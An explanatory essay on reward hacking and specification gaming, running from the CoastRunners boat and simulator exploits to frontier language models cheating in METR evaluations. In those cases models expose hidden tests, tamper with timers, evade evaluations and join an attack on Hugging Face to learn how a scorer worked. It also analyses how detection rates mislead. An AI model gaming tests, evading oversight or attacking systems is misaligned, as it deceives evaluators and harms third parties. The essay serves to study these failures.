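In the video game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along a race course, but not for making progress around it. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would still mean a good race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how their agent instead learned to circle in a lagoon, timing its movements to hit three targets each time they reappeared. The agent caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored more than is possible by completing the course normally.

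The agent's average score was 20% above that of human players. Everitt and colleagues treat this figure as the margin over a winning strategy, but OpenAI does not report that margin. Their suggestion that a less greedy agent might race properly still mostly holds when the figure is read correctly. If people average 100 points, the agent averages 120. An agent willing to give up a fifth of that would accept 96, so it would accept ordinary human play, though an average player may not win.

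The badly chosen measure was what DeepMind (2020) calls a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based, meaning that the reward for each step equals the change in some fixed score for the agent's position. If that score were the distance covered along the course, a boat that circled back to its starting point would earn a total of zero, ignoring discounting, because its gains and losses would cancel out. The reward for the lagoon targets was not potential-based, because the boat received it again on every lap.

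A bicycle-riding agent from 1998, listed in Victoria Krakovna's *Specification Gaming Examples*, had the same problem. Its designers rewarded it for approaching a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. On a circle with 50 metres of approach and 50 metres of retreat, such an agent earns 50 metres' worth of reward per lap, which an equal penalty for retreat would have cancelled.

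### The robot hand

After the boat race, OpenAI suggested, as one remedy, letting people judge the agent's behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a test of this idea, done with DeepMind, in which one agent learned to fool its judges.

The method repeats three steps:

1. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one.
2. A program called a reward model fits a reward function to the person's choices.
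3. The agent trains on that reward, and new clips go to the person.

A simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 such choices by a person. Making them took the person less than an hour, while the robot gathered about 70 hours of experience, so the person could have watched less than 2% of what it did.

In another task, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it placed itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. More human judges would not have helped as long as they all watched through the same camera. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

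The hand example is closer to the shower example than the boat race is, because the designers had chosen the right goal and the error arose in measuring it. But the camera recorded the scene accurately, from an angle that couldn't show the gap between the hand and the object.

Image classifiers can make similar mistakes. In one entry on Krakovna's list, a robot arm had to push a green object onto a red marker, and its reward came from a classifier trained on pictures of the finished task. The arm moved in a peculiar way that made the classifier output a success probability of 1.0, although the object was not on the marker. The classifier's training data had included no failures of this kind. Except for the cause, this case is almost identical to the example of the robot in the shower. It is unclear from the entry whether the arm was real or simulated.

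### Faults in simulators

Some of the best-described cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which make many random variants of a design, score each with a fitness function, and breed new variants from the highest scorers. The fitness score corresponds to observed reward, although an individual variant need not learn anything. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such experiments.

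In 1997 Robert Feldt used this method to design control software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to it. A good solution stops the aircraft quickly without straining the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The simulator could not store very large forces, so they rolled over to zero, just as a counter that runs from 0 to 65,535 shows 65,536 as 0. An enormous force could therefore register as zero, and the program gave a perfect score to a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft.

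This case resembles the version of the shower example in which water makes the robot's software overrun its memory. In both, an accidental fault gives a terrible state the best possible reading. But the robot gets a reading of 1 whatever happens in the shower, while Feldt's simulator measured moderate forces correctly and failed only when the force was extreme, so tests with ordinary landings would not have revealed the fault.

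Feldt noticed something was wrong because the results were too good for such a hard problem. After finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, Feldt suspected the simulator. If the fault had improved the scores by only a few per cent, Feldt might have mistaken the improvement for progress.

Another case from the same collection involved no plan, though it looks like deliberate interference. GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolution, scored each candidate by comparing its output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate a perfect score. The researchers noticed the sudden run of perfect scores, inspected the candidates by hand, and found that they were still broken.

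The candidate tampered with the inputs to the reward program, in the terms of Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper. But it came from random changes to code, so it had no model of how its score was calculated. The effect also differed from that of the shower, because every candidate now had a perfect score, and the scores gave the algorithm no basis for favouring the one that had deleted the files. A house robot whose sensor read 1 in every room would likewise have no reason to choose the shower over any other room.

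### Looking for a real broken sensor

The best match for the shower example would be a physical robot or an industrial controller that learned to exploit a sensor that had actually failed. None of the 32 anecdotes published by Lehman and colleagues describes such a case, but three physical examples on Krakovna's list come close.

The closest case is a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner connected it to a neural network. The owner rewarded speed and penalised contact with the bumper sensors, hoping the robot would learn to avoid obstacles. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers at the back. The observed reward was too high whenever the robot hit something behind it, so the reward was corrupt in a predictable set of situations. However, this happened because of a gap in sensor coverage, not because a sensor had failed. The only source is the owner's post on Twitter.

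A Lego robot from 2004 received reward for staying on a track. It could turn left, turn right or move forward, and it learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, so it avoided the curve ahead. Its sensor correctly detected that it was on the track, so the cause was the same as in the boat race.

In the third example, an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to configure an electronic circuit as an oscillator, which generates a regular signal. The resulting circuit instead acted as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. The measured signal was real, but the circuit was not generating it and would have failed in a room without computers. The circuit depended on its surroundings in a hidden way, as in the bathroom example, but again the measuring instrument worked.

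The lack of an exact match is weak evidence that the problem is rare. An engineer who finds a short-circuited sensor will probably replace it and record a hardware fault, regardless of what the robot learned in the meantime. Lehman and colleagues report that researchers similarly tend to treat such surprises as distractions, fix the bug, and publish only the final successful experiment.

### Cheating in tests of frontier models

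Many more cases now come from language models, mostly in tests of their programming ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, began cataloguing these cases by monitoring the models' written reasoning. In June 2025 it reported that recent models were cheating in its own tests. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*, the models cheated even though they were aware that users would not want this.

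*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, lists the main methods models used in METR's cases. The models exploited tests they could see, reused stored answers, or manipulated the timer that measured how fast their programs ran. The timer case is the closest to the wet sensor, except that the timer worked until the model interfered with it.

Gabor and colleagues report that METR's study of GPT-5 found cheating in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%. They also report that METR's automated detection missed 16.7% of real cases and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. At those rates, the detector would catch 15 of the 18 cases, miss 3 and raise about 35 false alarms. Seven in ten flags would be false, so someone would still have to read the flagged runs.

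A low average can also hide tasks where cheating is routine. A one-week student project published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated one of METR's tasks, in which a model has to speed up a training program. OpenAI's o3 model cheated in all ten runs. Ten runs is a small sample, but a model that cheated 74% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of cheating in all ten. Forbidding the model to copy a finished reference model did not help. Adding a line that threatened disqualification reduced the cheating to three runs in ten.

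By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to undermine measurements of what a model can do. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model revealed the secret tests with code it had hidden in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

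METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate depended mainly on how METR counted the runs with cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
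| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

The last row treats the observed reward as correct. The first may be too strict, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It had detected the false passes but still did not know what the true results would have been. Similarly, a house robot that identifies the shower reading as false still has to find out the shower's true reward.

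In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

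### Why the cases cannot give a rate

The published collections favour striking stories. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose the ones they called their "greatest hits". Krakovna's post introducing the list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, limits it to behaviour that is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. This rule is sensible for a collection of examples, but it leaves out the borderline cases needed for a count.

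METR's 2026 collection of incidents has a similar limitation. According to the *Progress Report March - June 2026*, the incidents come from companies' public reports, private disclosures to METR, and cheating in METR's tests. A company that monitors its models closely and reports what it finds will therefore contribute more incidents than one that does neither, even if their models behave identically.

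The collections also overlap. At least a dozen entries on Krakovna's list credit Lehman and colleagues. The boat race is both on that list and in the AI Incident Database, so adding up the entries would count it several times. The database lists it as a problem that arose after deployment, although OpenAI observed it in a research experiment.

Even a list without duplicates would lack a denominator, since thirty-two anecdotes could come from a thousand experiments or a million. The right denominator is also hard to choose. If 10 of 1,000 house robots end up standing in the shower, that is 1% of all the robots. But if only 20 of the 1,000 live in a house where the shower can wet the sensor, it is half of those that had the opportunity. Anecdotes also rarely include the details that *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting with any rate of reward hacking: what counts as one case, how many independent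 runs there were, whether the model could inspect the tests, who decided what was cheating, and whether the behaviour continued after the loophole was closed.

The most serious gap is that people can recognise a false reading only if they have some other measure of the truth. A robot with decoupled feedback needs a report from another room for the same reason. In several cases the second measure was a person looking at the result. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for the structure of underground rock that scored very well on a standard geological criterion. The experimenters were delighted, and the error was discovered only because an expert looked at the proposed layers and saw chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks that no geologist would accept.

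Charles Ofria studied self-copying computer programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so the system tested every mutant separately and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. The copying rate in the main population held steady at first, then began to rise, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying during the test. Ofria could see this only because the experiment also measured the rate in the main population; from the test readings alone, the safeguard would have seemed to be working.

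The faults that people discover are likely to be the obvious ones. Suppose 100 systems exploit a gross error and another 100 exploit a slight one, and people notice 90% of the first group but 5% of the second. A record of every known case would contain 90 gross errors and 5 slight ones. Readers would conclude that nearly all such errors are gross, although only half are.

Automated detection has the same weakness. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) modifies 89 programming tasks to record when an agent opens a hidden solution or reads the tests. Every recorded case is genuine, but the method misses all other ways of cheating, so its rates are a lower bound.

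A falling rate of misbehavior is also ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice tendencies that were more dangerous. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. The same doubt applies to Gray Swan's low rate for GPT-6.2 Sol.
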